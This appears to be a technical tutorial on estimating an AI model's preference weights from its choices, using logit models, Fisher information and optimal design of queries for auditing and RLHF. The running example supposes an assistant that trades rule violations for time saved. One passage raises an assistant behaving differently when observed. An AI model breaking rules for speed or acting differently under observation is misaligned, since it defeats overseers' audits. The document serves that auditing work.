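Butler and Whelan show that if arrows lead both ways between two items, their fitted probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If arrows lead only from i to j, the fitted probability that i wins is 1. If they lead neither way, the data don't determine the probability. Suppose an assistant sometimes prefers plan A to plan B and sometimes the reverse, and likewise for C and D, and that it once picked A over C. Under maximum likelihood, A and B then each beat both C and D with probability 1, although A and C were compared only once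 and the other three pairs were never compared.

Before collecting data, the observer can bound the probability that the condition will fail. Bong and Rinaldo prove that this probability is at most 2/√d, where d is the number of items, if the queries carry enough Fisher information about every split of the items. For 100 items the bound is 20 per cent, so the guarantee is useful mainly for large collections.

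When plans share attributes, the observer needs only overlap in the data. Suppose time is the only attribute, and the agent once chooses a plan that saves 2 minutes over one that saves none, and once chooses 4 minutes over 6. The graph of wins is not even connected, but the difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) are 2 and −2, so the data overlap and the estimated weight is 0.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to repeat Q. After the ten unanimous answers, it takes on average fewer than four more repetitions for the assistant to pick the slower plan, and the first such answer makes the estimate finite again. This assumes that the agent sometimes picks the other option. If the agent is very consistent, repeating the query adds little information, and the observer should try a query whose options are closer in utility.

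A Gaussian prior treats the weights as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation the observer chooses. The fit then maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalised log-likelihood is strictly concave and always reaches its maximum at finite weights.

David Firth's 1993 correction adds half the log determinant of the Fisher information matrix to the log-likelihood. For the logit rule, this matrix is the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood. Firth designed the correction to remove most of the small-sample bias in maximum likelihood estimates. In the running example, with two queries and two weights, it amounts to adding half a pick to each option of each query. Query Q then has 10.5 picks against 0.5, which gives log-odds of ln 21 = 3.04.

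The table applies each remedy to the ten unanimous answers to Q and the evenly split answers to P.

| Remedy | Minutes | Violations | Minutes per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| An eleventh answer to Q, for the slower plan | 1.15 | −4.61 | 4 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1 | 0.46 | −1.31 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 3 | 1.10 | −4.21 | 3.8 |
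| Firth's correction | 1.52 | −6.09 | 4 |

The estimates of the weight on minutes differ by more than a factor of three. The narrow prior gives the closest estimate, but only because 1 is a sensible scale for this assistant. It also shrinks the larger weight more, so the assistant seems more willing to break rules than it is. The prior's effect also depends on the units. If the observer measured time in hours, the true weight would be 30, and the same prior would shrink the estimate to a small fraction of that.

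Another drawback of the Gaussian prior is that it returns an answer even if the queries fail the rank test. With evenly split answers to query P alone, it gives (0, 0) without any warning. Firth's correction makes the problem visible, because the determinant is then zero and its logarithm is undefined. The correction also gives equivalent answers whether time is measured in minutes or hours. However, it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half by an amount that depends on which queries the observer asked, and that is hard to defend as a belief about the agent.

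For items with their own utilities, Yan adds a small number ε to both items' win counts in every pair the agent has compared. An earlier method added ε to every pair, compared or not, and in Yan's four-item example its ranking changed when ε went from 0.1 to 0.5. With Yan's version, the ranking stayed the same for every ε from 0.001 to 2, but the worth of the third item relative to the first ranged from 0.0005 to 0.5. An observer who needs exchange rates between items, and not just their order, therefore has to choose ε carefully.

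Sablica and colleagues recommend testing for separation before applying any correction, because a penalised fit doesn't show whether the ordinary estimate exists. An observer who finds separation after ten unanimous answers to Q can still report a lower limit on the weight on minutes, but no upper one. A weight below 0.40 would produce those answers less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

### Models without a concave likelihood

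The proof of concavity assumed that utility is linear in θ. If a neural network computes the utilities, as in most reward models for language models, the Hessian gains a second term, the curvature of the chosen option's utility minus the average curvature of all the options' utilities. This term can have either sign, so the likelihood may not be concave. For example, a network with a single hidden unit might give a plan the utility a × b × minutes, with a and b unknown. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) both give a minute a utility of 0.5, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives it a utility of 0. If 0.5 fits the data best, the likelihood has equal maxima at the two pairs and is lower at the midpoint, so it cannot be concave.

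These two peaks are harmless because they describe the same utilities. But larger networks may have lower peaks that describe different utilities, and a fit can stop at one of them. McFadden warned in 1976 that giving up concavity may require considerable extra computation. The observer can restore concavity by fitting only the last layer's weights and freezing the rest of the network, which makes utility linear in the unknowns again.

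Mixtures of utility functions lose concavity for a similar reason. The probability of an answer is a sum over the components, and the logarithm of a sum of logit probabilities need not be concave. Suppose an assistant values a minute at 3 units in a random half of its choices and ignores time in the rest. It picks a plan that saves one minute 73 per cent of the time and a plan that saves three minutes 75 per cent of the time. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, but replacing both with their average, 1.5, changes them to 82 and 99 per cent.

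Random lapses also make the log-likelihood non-concave. If the agent answers at random a tenth of the time, it picks the first option with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(θ·z), so every answer has a probability above 0.05, however badly the weights predict it. As the weights get worse, an answer's log-likelihood therefore falls and then levels off, whereas a concave function that has started to fall must keep falling at least as steeply. The total log-likelihood can then have several peaks, with a different group of answers attributed to lapses at each.

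In all of these cases, the usual precaution is to run the fit from many starting points and keep the best result. If the runs reach different likelihoods, then lower peaks exist, but a better peak may exist elsewhere even if all the runs agree.

Fitting the weights takes more care when the agent plans ahead, because the value of an action then depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose an assistant can open a settings menu. Once inside, it must switch logging on, which it values at w, or off, which it values at −w. Leaving the menu closed is worth 0. A common model computes the value of each action assuming that all later actions are optimal, then applies the logit rule to those values. Opening the menu is then worth the larger of w and −w, which is |w|.

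In general, an optimal action value is the maximum, over all the plans that could follow, of functions linear in θ, so it is convex in θ. The log-likelihood adds the chosen action's value, which is convex, to a concave term, so the sum can curve upward or downward. For example, if the assistant opens the menu and switches logging on, the slope of the log-likelihood jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 as w passes zero. The slope of a concave function never increases, so this log-likelihood is not concave.

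Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming that the agent also allows for its own future randomness. Each state has a value V equal to the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated action values, instead of the maximum action value. In a deterministic task with a fixed end and no discounting, the log-probability of an action is its reward plus V at the next state minus V at the current one. Summed over a complete run, every V except the first cancels, leaving the total reward minus V at the start. V at the start is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated total rewards of all complete plans, so the run is a single logit choice from a very large query.

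If the reward is linear in θ, everything proved for queries also holds here. The log-likelihood is concave, and its gradient is the attributes, or features, of the observed runs minus those expected under the model. In the example, the three plans are worth 0, w and −w, and the log-probability of switching logging on is w − ln(1 + exp(w) + exp(−w)), which is concave in w.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also treat random environments. They look for the most random behaviour that matches the agent's average features, and the reward weights are the penalties that enforce the match. They minimise a function of θ that is convex because it is a maximum, over policies, of functions linear in θ. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) uses the same duality to show that the maximum likelihood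 problem is concave when the reward is linear. As with queries, concavity does not make the answer unique. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) finds that, with an unrestricted reward, the likelihood is flat along potential shaping, the family of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

The cancellation also requires complete runs. An observer who sees only whether the assistant opens the menu has to add up the probabilities of the two plans that start that way. If the assistant opens it in 8 of 10 runs, the maximum-entropy likelihood has two equal peaks, at w = 1.32 and w = −1.32, corresponding to an assistant that wants logging on and one that wants it off.

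## Measuring what a query is worth with Fisher information

When the log-likelihood is sharply curved at its peak, a small change in the weights makes the recorded choices much less probable, so the data determine the weights precisely. When it is nearly flat, very different weights fit almost equally well. The Fisher information matrix is the expected curvature. As the previous section showed, this curvature does not depend on the answers under the logit rule, so the observer can use it to compare lists of queries before asking any of them. The examples again use τ = 1.

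### The information in one answer

Take a two-option query with difference vector z, and let p be the probability that the agent picks the first option. By the gradient formula in the previous section, the answer adds (1 − p)z to the gradient if the agent picks the first option and −pz if it picks the second. At the true weights these contributions average to zero. Fisher information measures their spread, as the average of each contribution multiplied by its own transpose:

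p · (1 − p)²zzᵀ + (1 − p) · p²zzᵀ = p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, use the same formula for comparisons between items. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is largest, at 0.25, when the agent is equally likely to pick either option. It falls to 0.018 when the agent picks the better option about 98 per cent of the time, because the observer learns little from an almost certain answer. The factor zzᵀ grows with the square of the attribute differences. At other temperatures, the whole expression is divided by τ².

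For query P, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and z is (4, 1), so the Fisher information matrix for one answer has rows (4, 1) and (1, 0.25). For query Q, p(1 − p) is 0.197 and the matrix has rows (0.786, 0) and (0, 0). The zeros appear because an answer to Q gives no information about violations.

The result is the negative of the Hessian from the previous section. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of ln P(i). The probabilities in a query add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. That derivative is Σᵢ P(i)(gᵢgᵢᵀ + Hᵢ), so the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ equals minus the average of Hᵢ. This holds for any smooth choice model. In the linear logit model, Hᵢ is also the same whichever option the agent picks, so the expected curvature equals the curvature of the recorded data at any given weights.

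In other models, the observed and expected curvature can differ. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, allow many kinds of noise. They use the observed curvature for answers they already have and the expected curvature for answers they might collect next.

With more than two options, the information is likewise minus the Hessian, which is the covariance matrix of the attributes. Another way to write it shows which options contribute most:

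Σ P(i)P(j)(xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over every pair of options. A pair adds a lot if its options differ widely and the agent often picks both.

### From information to standard errors

The log-likelihoods of independent answers add, so their information matrices add too. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) writes the total, for answers in any number of categories, as a sum over experimental settings, with each setting's matrix multiplied by the number of answers collected there. A hundred answers to each of P and Q give a matrix with rows (478.6, 100) and (100, 25). For a language model, the matrices can be added if each query starts a fresh conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them, and then a hundred answers could give little more information than one.

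The inverse of the total information matrix I gives the standard errors. The log-likelihood is almost quadratic near its peak, so the error in the estimate is roughly I⁻¹ times the gradient at the true weights. The gradient has covariance I, so the error has covariance I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹ = I⁻¹. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) gives the exact large-sample statement. It also gives the Cramér-Rao inequality, which implies that no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than I⁻¹.

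In the example, the diagonal entries of I⁻¹ are 0.0127 and 0.243, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.051. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors, which are 0.11 for the weight on minutes (true value 0.5) and 0.49 for the weight on violations (true value −2). Each standard error is therefore about a quarter of the size of its weight.

The observer can estimate the exchange rate more accurately. The rate is −θ₂/θ₁, where θ₁ is the weight on minutes and θ₂ the weight on violations, and its derivatives with respect to the two weights are −8 and −2. The variance of the estimate is approximately c·I⁻¹c with c = (−8, −2), or 0.16, so the standard error is 0.40 minutes, a tenth of the true rate of 4. The errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.91, so an observer who overestimates the assistant's liking for speed usually also overestimates its dislike of violations,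 and most of the error cancels in the ratio.

200 answers to the three-option query that offers P's plan, Q's plan and the alternative together give standard errors of 0.09 and 0.29 for the weights and 0.43 for the exchange rate. The weight estimates are more precise than those from the same number of answers to two-option queries, but the calculation relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the two-option queries don't need.

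These figures are large-sample approximations. With ten answers to Q, the formula gives a standard error of 0.36 for the weight on minutes, even though 4 per cent of such samples are unanimous and give no finite estimate. With a hundred answers, the chance of unanimity is negligible. The observer also has to calculate p from estimated weights, since the true ones are unknown.

### Summarising a design in one number

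A design lists the queries and the share of the budget each one gets. One design may measure minutes better and another violations, so to rank them the observer has to reduce each design's Fisher information matrix to a single number. According to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), Jack Kiefer started naming these summaries by letters in 1958, and the names are still used.

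A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The weights that remain plausible given the data form an ellipsoid (an ellipse for two weights), whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the weights. An E-optimal design minimises the largest eigenvalue of the inverse, which is the variance in the direction in which the weights are estimated least precisely. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all allowed queries. In this section, prediction variance means the variance of the predicted choice probability divided by the variance of a single answer, which equals p(1 − p)z·I⁻¹z. A c-optimal design minimises the variance of one chosen combination of the weights.

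The table shows how an observer should divide 200 answers between P and Q under each criterion if the true weights are (0.5, −2).

| Criterion | What it makes as small as possible | Answers to P | Answers to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Volume of the plausible region | 100 | 100 |
| A | Sum of the variances of the weights | 60 | 140 |
| E | Variance in the worst direction | 60 | 140 |
| G | Worst relative variance of a predicted choice | 100 | 100 |
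| c | Variance of the exchange rate | 200 | 0 |

The A-optimal design favours Q because the weight on violations is harder to measure than the weight on minutes, and most of the error in it comes from Q. The observer calculates the weight on violations by subtracting four times the weight on minutes from the log-odds on P, so any error in the weight on minutes is multiplied by four.

D-optimality is popular because it doesn't depend on units. Huan and colleagues note that a D-optimal design stays D-optimal under any invertible linear change of the parameters, which is not true in general of the other criteria. For example, if the observer measures time in hours instead of minutes, the weight on time becomes 30 and its variance grows 3,600-fold. The A-optimal split changes from 60 and 140 to 6 and 194, although nothing about the assistant has changed. An observer who prefers the A- or E-criterion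 should therefore first choose units in which an error of one unit matters equally for every weight.

The total budget does not affect the best shares. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) notes that multiplying the information matrix by a constant leaves the optimal design unchanged under every standard criterion. An observer with 2,000 answers should therefore use the same shares as one with 200, apart from rounding.

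Huan and colleagues warn that maximising the trace of the information matrix is not equivalent to A-optimality, although it avoids inverting the matrix. The trace is 4.25 for an answer to P and only 0.79 for an answer to Q, so maximising it would mean asking P every time, which would make the two weights impossible to separate.

The best criterion depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know when the assistant will break a rule cares about the exchange rate, while someone building a simulator of the assistant needs good predictions everywhere. Azari Soufiani and colleagues add a criterion for predicting which of two options an agent prefers, but not how strongly.

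### Checking that a design is optimal

The number of possible designs is infinite, so an observer cannot prove that one is best by trying the others. For D-optimality, a theorem of Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz from 1960 replaces that search with a short calculation. Let M be the information matrix of a design per answer, and let k be the number of weights. For every allowed query, including those the design leaves out, calculate

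d(z) = p(1 − p)z·M⁻¹z.

The design is D-optimal exactly when no allowed query has d(z) above k. Every query that an optimal design uses has d(z) equal to k. By the same theorem, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, which is why those two rows of the table agree.

The proof starts by moving a small share of the budget from the current design to a new query z. Kahle and colleagues give d(z) − k as the rate at which the logarithm of the determinant then changes. If this rate is positive for some query, the design can be improved. If it is positive for none, no small change improves the design, and no large change does either, because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of M. The average of d(z) over the queries in a design, weighted by their shares, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is always k. The largest d(z) therefore can't fall below k, and a design that brings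 it down to k is also G-optimal.

With 100 answers each to P and Q, d is 2 for both queries, which equals the number of weights, so the even split is the best design if P and Q are the only queries available. Suppose the observer may also use query R, which offers a plan that breaks one more rule and saves no time, so z = (0, 1). The assistant picks this plan 12 per cent of the time, so p(1 − p) is only 0.105. But the even split measures the weight on violations so poorly that d for R is 5.1. This exceeds 2, so the design fails the check, and some budget should go to R.

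Dropping Q is best. With half the answers on P and half on R, d is 2 for both P and R and 1.33 for Q, so the new design passes. With 200 answers, the standard errors fall from 0.11 to 0.09 for minutes and from 0.49 to 0.31 for violations. The standard error of the exchange rate stays at 0.40 because it depends only on the answers to P.

Search software uses the same calculation, repeatedly adding weight to the query with the largest d(z) until that maximum is close enough to k. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* describes several such algorithms and notes that the simplest are guaranteed to converge, but slowly.

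Huan and colleagues cite an upper bound of k(k + 1)/2 on the number of different queries that an optimal design needs for k weights. For ten weights, a D-optimal design of two-option queries therefore needs at most 55 different queries, and at least ten to pass the rank test. Similar checks exist for the A- and c-criteria. All these checks use choice probabilities calculated from assumed weights, so a design that passes is only locally optimal.

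### When the best design on paper is useless

The c-optimal design in the table has a serious flaw because it cannot identify the weights. The derivatives of the exchange rate, (−8, −2), are −2 times the difference vector of P, so at the true weights the variance of the estimated exchange rate depends only on how well the observer knows the log-odds on P. Moving all 200 answers to P cuts the standard error of that estimate from 0.40 to 0.28 minutes. But the information matrix then has rows (800, 200) and (200, 50), and its determinant is zero. As in the rank-test example, an assistant with both weights equal to zero fits the answers equally well, and its exchange rate is undefined.

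Suppose the assistant picks the faster plan in 104 of the 200 answers. The log-odds are then 0.08, so 4θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.08 and the exchange rate is 4 − 0.08/θ₁. The rate is 3.84 if the weight on minutes, θ₁, is 0.5, 2.4 if it is 0.05, and 5.6 if it is −0.05. The standard error of 0.28 assumes that the observer already knows this weight, which the observer cannot learn from answers to P alone.

*Optimum design accounting for the global nonlinear behavior of the model* (2013) addresses this problem in other nonlinear models by modifying the criterion. The resulting designs are slightly worse for the quantity of interest but let the analyst estimate all the parameters. In the running example, 150 answers to P and 50 to Q give standard errors of 0.33 for the exchange rate and 0.16 for the weight on minutes. The observer loses a little apparent accuracy but can rule out an assistant that cares about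 nothing.

### Singular matrices and identifiability

A matrix with a determinant of zero is singular and has no inverse. In *Identification in Parametric Models*, Rothenberg (1971) proved that under weak conditions a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix is not singular. "Locally" means that no other nearby vector gives the same probabilities. Unidentified parameters cannot be consistently estimated (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006).

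For the linear logit model, checking whether the Fisher information matrix is singular is equivalent to the earlier rank test, because at any weights the log-likelihood is flat only along the null space of Z. The information matrix is therefore singular at all weights or at none. If it is nonsingular, the weights are identifiable globally as well as locally.

Other models can be worse. In the settings-menu example from the previous section, w is the value of logging to the assistant. An observer who sees the assistant open the menu 80 per cent of the time cannot tell w = 1.32 from w = −1.32. Both values are locally identifiable, because the information per run is 0.12 at each. After 100 runs the observer would report a standard error of 0.29 around whichever value the fit found, with no indication that the opposite value fits equally well.

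In the example, w is identifiable at w = 0 even though the information there is zero, because no other value of w makes the assistant open the menu exactly two thirds of the time. The notes *Rothenberg (1971)* exclude this case by requiring the rank of the information matrix to be constant in a neighbourhood of the true parameters. Here the rank drops from 1 to 0 at the single point w = 0.

### Reading the eigenvalues

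Most real designs fall between perfectly balanced and singular, and the eigenvalues of the information matrix show where. Each eigenvalue measures the information about the weights in the direction of its eigenvector, and one over its square root is the standard error in that direction.

With 100 answers each to P and Q, the Fisher information matrix has eigenvalues 499.7 and 3.9. The eigenvector for the larger one is (0.98, 0.21), close to the direction of P's difference vector, and the standard error along it is 0.04. Along the other eigenvector, (0.21, −0.98), the standard error is 0.50. Moving the weights in this second direction increases both the assistant's preference for speed and its aversion to violations, which hardly affects its choices in P. The observer therefore estimates the balance between the two weights much more precisely than their overall size.

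The earlier pair of queries, with difference vectors (4, 1) and (4.1, 1), passes the rank test, but with 100 answers to each, the smaller eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is only 0.007. The standard errors are 2.8 for minutes and 11.5 for violations, several times the true weights. The observer would need about 126,000 answers to this pair to measure the weight on minutes as precisely as 200 answers to P and Q do.

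Small eigenvalues are normal when there are many parameters. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied physical properties such as mass and friction for 26 robots and found that the information was concentrated in a few of these properties. Their exploration method drops directions with eigenvalues below a threshold and picks a small set of parameters that the remaining directions can distinguish. In navigation and manipulation tasks, this selection improved performance by 35 per cent, and reducing the influence of the other parameters improved it by 22 per cent.

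A robot that only has to get better at its task can reasonably drop directions with little information, but an auditor has to be more careful because one of those directions may be the one that matters. If no query varies rule-breaking under observation, the eigenvalue for that attribute is zero, and an auditor who drops it leaves out the question of whether the assistant behaves differently when someone is watching. Nonzero eigenvalues also change with the units of the attributes, so the observer should compare each standard error with the size of effect that would matter.

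### Pseudo-inverses and priors

When the Fisher information matrix is singular, software often returns a pseudo-inverse instead of an error. The pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. A zero eigenvalue in a covariance matrix means zero variance, so directions about which the data contain no information appear to be known exactly.

With all 200 answers on P, the pseudo-inverse gives standard errors of 0.033 for minutes and 0.008 for violations, far smaller than the 0.11 and 0.49 from the sensible design. If the answers split evenly, removing the null-space part of the weights again gives (0, 0). The pseudo-inverse makes this wrong estimate look precise, even though it is 15 standard errors from the true weight on minutes and 240 from the true weight on violations.

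When the Fisher information matrix is singular, no unbiased estimator of all the parameters has a finite variance. An analyst can obtain one by adding constraints, such as fixing one parameter at a known value. In *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse of a Singular Fisher Information Matrix*, Li and Yeh (2011) prove that the pseudo-inverse is the Cramér-Rao bound under one particular set of constraints. They also prove that this set gives the smallest total variance of all the sets that add no more constraints than necessary, so the pseudo-inverse can make the estimates look more precise than another such set would.

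Their main example comes from radio communication, where a receiver cannot separate the strength of a signal from the strength of the channel that carried it. Engineers solve this by agreeing on one symbol in advance, which makes the constraint true. Nobody has fixed any part of the assistant's objective in this way. *Experimental Collapse in Virophysics* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to laboratory tests for viruses, explains that a pseudo-inverse may describe uncertainty about the identifiable part of the parameters but does not make the rest identifiable. For the contrast 4θ₁ + θ₂, which P identifies, the pseudo-inverse gives the correct standard error of 0.14.

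A prior hides the failure in a different way. Bayesian versions of the criteria add the inverse of the prior covariance to the information matrix, and Huan and colleagues note that the sum is always invertible if the prior covers every direction. With all 200 answers on P and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the reported uncertainties are 0.24 and 0.97. A million more answers to P would leave these reasonable-looking values almost unchanged. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the uncertainties become 2.4 and 9.7.

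The Bayesian figures at least describe the observer's beliefs accurately, if the observer really holds the prior. To find out which conclusions rest on data rather than on the prior, the observer can calculate the eigenvalues without the prior, or double the prior's standard deviation and see which reported uncertainties also double.

### Valuing queries by the policy they train

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect choices to train a model, so an error in the weights matters only if it makes the trained model worse. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) build a design criterion on this idea in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* Because responses are cheap to generate and human comparisons are expensive, they propose generating many responses to each prompt and buying labels only for the most informative pairs.

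They train the model with direct preference optimization. They score the trained policy, which is the probability the model gives each response, by its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The highest-scoring policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / penalty strength), which is a version of the logit rule.

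The argument has two steps. Near the best policy, the loss in value from an error e in the parameters is roughly proportional to e·Ie, where I is the Fisher information of the policy itself. If the model's scores are linear in its parameters, I is the covariance of the response features under the policy. Errors are therefore costly in directions where the model's likely responses differ, and harmless in directions where they are alike. The second step is to average this loss over the errors that a design produces. The result is the criterion

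tr(I Σ⁺),

where Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the labelled pairs, g is the scaled difference in features between the two responses, and Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. In the terms used above, this resembles an A-optimal design in which each direction is weighted by its effect on the policy. Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which the assumption of bounded scores keeps within fixed limits.

The criterion changes the allocation of answers in the running example. Suppose a developer uses answers to P and Q to train a model that chooses among the three plans of the three-option query. Minimising the trace allocates about 91 answers to P and 109 to Q, compared with 60 and 140 under A-optimality. The hardest direction to measure, which scales both weights together, has little effect on choices among these plans, so the design puts less emphasis on measuring it.

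Han and colleagues prove that when the number of labels n is large enough, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times tr(I Σ⁺)/n, with high probability. They also prove that no estimation method can reduce the shortfall, averaged over a prior on the true parameters, below another constant times the same quantity. Both bounds depend on the design in the same way, which justifies ranking designs by the trace. But the two constants may be far apart, so the bounds don't closely predict the actual loss.

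Both results require the labelled pairs to cover every identifiable direction. Otherwise, a design could lower the trace of the pseudo-inverse by ignoring a direction altogether. In the running example, this trace is 0.001 with all 200 answers on P and 0.256 with the even split, so a naive optimiser would choose the useless design. Han and colleagues' software prevents this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it.

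The ideal design depends on the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead and prove that this raises the trace by at most a factor that depends on how far apart the two sets of parameters are. In simulations with known rewards, this design did almost as well as the ideal one, and both beat choosing pairs uniformly. Favouring responses the starting model was likely to give did worst, because the most probable responses were not the most informative to compare.

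They then tested the method on language models, first by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. In one version, the method selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts with two responses each, while the benchmark used the first 175. In a second version, the method chose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each of 175 prompts. The selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model in both versions, over 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of the second.

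The larger test trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on comparisons selected from a pool of 160,800 in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's responses to 500 test prompts against the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. With budgets of 50 and 60 per cent of the pool, the model had a higher win rate when trained on the selected data than on an arbitrary selection of the same size, at all three sampling temperatures.

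These results are good evidence that selecting comparisons by information works better than taking them as they come. They are weaker evidence for this criterion, because none of the experiments tested it against a D- or A-optimal design. The language-model tests also replaced the real parameters with a linear approximation based on the model's internal representations. In the larger test, Han and colleagues compressed those representations to 128 dimensions. Part of the gain may therefore come from covering those dimensions evenly, which a D-optimal design would also do.

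## Choosing queries when the objective is roughly known

The information in a query depends on the weights the observer wants to learn, so choosing queries requires a guess at them, perhaps from a small pilot study. A design that is best only if the guess is right is called locally optimal, and a wrong guess makes it less efficient. The examples below use the assistant's true weights, (0.5, −2), with τ = 1, as if the observer had guessed them exactly.

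### How large a difference to offer

One answer gives information p(1 − p)zzᵀ, and it is hard to make both factors large. The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest when the agent is about equally likely to choose either option. Large attribute differences increase zzᵀ, but they usually make one option clearly better, so the answer becomes predictable and p(1 − p) shrinks.

Suppose the observer wants only the weight on minutes, and offers pairs of plans that differ only in time.

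| Minutes saved | P(faster plan) | p(1 − p) | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.24 |
| 2 (query Q) | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.79 |
| 4.8 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.36 |

Offering 4.8 minutes instead of 2 more than doubles the information, so 100 answers give a standard error of 0.075 instead of 0.113.

To find the best difference z for any weight θ, let L = θz be the log-odds. The information is p(1 − p)L²/θ², and since θ is fixed, it is greatest when p(1 − p)L² is greatest. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of p(1 − p)L², which is 1 − 2p + 2/L, to zero gives (2p − 1)L = 2, so L ≈ 2.399 and p ≈ 0.917. Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived the same condition for transport surveys in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, where the usual advice was to offer options that were almost equally attractive.

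They also state, without a formal proof, a limit on how precisely any single weight can be learned. Multiplying all the weights by 1 + t changes each log-odds L by tL, so an answer carries information p(1 − p)L² about t, which is at most 0.439. So even an observer who already knew every ratio between the weights could not learn their overall size from n answers with a relative error below 1/√(0.439n). For 100 answers, this limit is 15 per cent, whichever queries are used.

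### Two weights at once

Now suppose the observer wants to estimate both weights, and every query offers a plan that saves m minutes and breaks one more rule, so z = (m, 1). The log-odds of choosing that plan are 0.5m − 2, where the slope is the weight on minutes and the intercept is the weight on violations. The choice probability is therefore a logistic function of m.

If the observer splits the queries evenly between m₁ and m₂, the determinant of the information matrix is λ₁λ₂(m₁ − m₂)²/4, where λ = p(1 − p). By symmetry the best log-odds are c and −c, which makes the determinant proportional to λ²c². Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (2p − 1)c = 1, so c = 1.543 and the probabilities are 0.824 and 0.176. These are less extreme than 0.917 because predictable answers make both weights harder to estimate, while spreading the queries out improves only the estimate of the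 slope. Toner and colleagues had noticed that their rule failed once the utility function included a constant.

In the running example, the best values of m are 7.1 and 0.9. The assistant usually accepts 7.1 minutes in exchange for a violation and usually refuses 0.9. With 100 answers to each, the standard errors are 0.06 for minutes, 0.30 for violations and 0.37 for the exchange rate. The even split between P and Q gave 0.11, 0.49 and 0.40. Statisticians compare such designs by D-efficiency, the ratio of their determinants raised to the power 1/k, where k is the number of weights. The split between P and Q has a D-efficiency of 50 per cent, so it needs twice as many answers to match the better design.

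### Why the attributes need limits

The last design is D-optimal only if no plan may break more than one extra rule. Without that limit, no best design exists. Multiplying query P by ten gives a plan that saves 40 more minutes and breaks ten more rules. The assistant is still indifferent, so p(1 − p) stays at 0.25, but zzᵀ is a hundred times larger. The standard error of the exchange rate from 100 answers falls from 0.40 minutes to 0.04. Multiplying P by a hundred would reduce it to 0.004, so the precision of a ratio has no upper limit, unlike that of the weights themselves.

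This precision is mostly illusory. If the true rate is 4.2 minutes instead of 4, the log-odds at a hundred times P are −10, and the assistant refuses practically every time. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth violation is as bad as the first. An observer should therefore limit each attribute to the range in which a weighted sum is plausible and in which the agent will have to choose. Many of the best queries then lie at the edge of that range, so the limits should be chosen as carefully as the criterion.

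### Utility balance

Designers of early choice experiments assumed that all the weights were zero. Under that assumption, both options in a query are equally likely to be chosen, so p(1 − p) is always 0.25 and the observer only has to vary the attributes widely and independently. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable guesses at the weights lead to better designs, because the observer can then match options with more similar utilities in each query.

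The running example shows the gain. A plan that saves 8 more minutes and breaks one rule fewer has log-odds of 6 against its alternative, so the answer is almost certain. If the observer swaps the violations between the two plans, the faster plan breaks one rule more and the log-odds fall to 2. The attribute differences are as large as before, but p(1 − p) is 43 times larger. Hauser and Toubia (2005) report in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that swaps and relabelling of this kind raised the efficiency of one of Huber and Zwerina's designs by 33 per cent. Eleven of the revised design's 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the original.

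But balancing the utilities perfectly in every query makes θ·z = 0 for every row of Z, so the design fails the rank test, as it did when every query offered 4 minutes per violation. Hauser and Toubia make this point about surveys in which people rate how strongly they prefer one option, and the algebra is the same for choices. They note with approval that Huber and Zwerina's improved design was not perfectly balanced.

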